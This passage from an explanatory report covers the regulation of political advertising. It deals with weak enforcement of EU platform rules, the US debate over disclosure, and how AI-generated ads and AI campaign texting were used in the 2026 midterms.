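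Political advertisements continued to appear anyway. Liberties describes three Hungarian Facebook pages that ran 1,257 advertisements promoting the justice minister, only 45 of which Meta classified as political. Another page used AI-generated videos, without disclosing the use of AI, to spread fear of war in the same minister's constituency. Meta had removed only 15 of that page's 129 advertisements by mid-February. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that in Cyprus, researchers found at least 2,457 political advertisements that had passed Meta's checks. Meta seemed to check each advertisement's content, while Google verified the advertiser's identity and let far fewer through.

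The withdrawal may also have changed who benefits from online campaigning. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) notes that Germany's far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of political spending on the major platforms before the 2025 election, so it lost less from the withdrawal than its rivals. The group thinks this probably helped shape the 2026 election in Saxony-Anhalt, but spending figures alone can't show that.

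### US rules and the dispute over disclosure

*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that the United States has no federal rules specifically for AI in political advertisements. Federal rules do require many paid online advertisements to name their sponsor. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) in campaign advertisements, but NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) notes that some don't require a disclaimer. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

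Supporters of disclosure argue that rivals and journalists can't answer a claim they never see. In Cyprus, for example, anonymous advertisements spread false claims about opinion polls just before the vote.

Opponents say disclosure rules can restrict free speech by forcing people to add statements to their messages or by discouraging publishers from carrying those messages. The US Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for election advertising in *Citizens United* in 2010, but in 2019 an appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their websites. In 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. A rule that only requires advertisers to disclose who paid is therefore easier to defend than one that restricts what an advertisement may contain.

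Campaigns also have a legitimate reason to keep their targeting data secret, since a rival could use it to work out their plans. Regulators could publish the data after the vote or show it only to vetted researchers. But delayed publication would not help a candidate who needs to correct a false claim before election day.

Others doubt that political advertising influences voters enough to justify these rules. AlgoSoc reports that research has found relatively small effects and that precise targeting is rare. In the elections it studied, the median share of budgets spent on advertisements with three or more targeting criteria was about 7 percent. This is a good argument against elaborate rules for ordinary advertisements, but a weaker one against rules for chatbots, which were more persuasive than a campaign video in at least one experiment. The current rules reveal less about conversations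 than about advertisements with a fixed text.

### Evidence from the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project estimates that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, found that many of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI.

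More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists told NHPR that the advertisements had not swayed voters as intended, partly because many were absurd. The strategists may be right, but the losses don't prove it, because nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the advertisements.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how platforms delivered political advertisements during the midterms. The closest was the test of chatbots' answers to voters, but it did not examine the campaigns' own systems. CBS News reports that one firm sent more than 3 million texts, which led to 35,000 AI conversations. The campaigns received the transcripts, so an auditor could check a random sample with the voters' names removed, but no federal law requires campaigns to release the transcripts.
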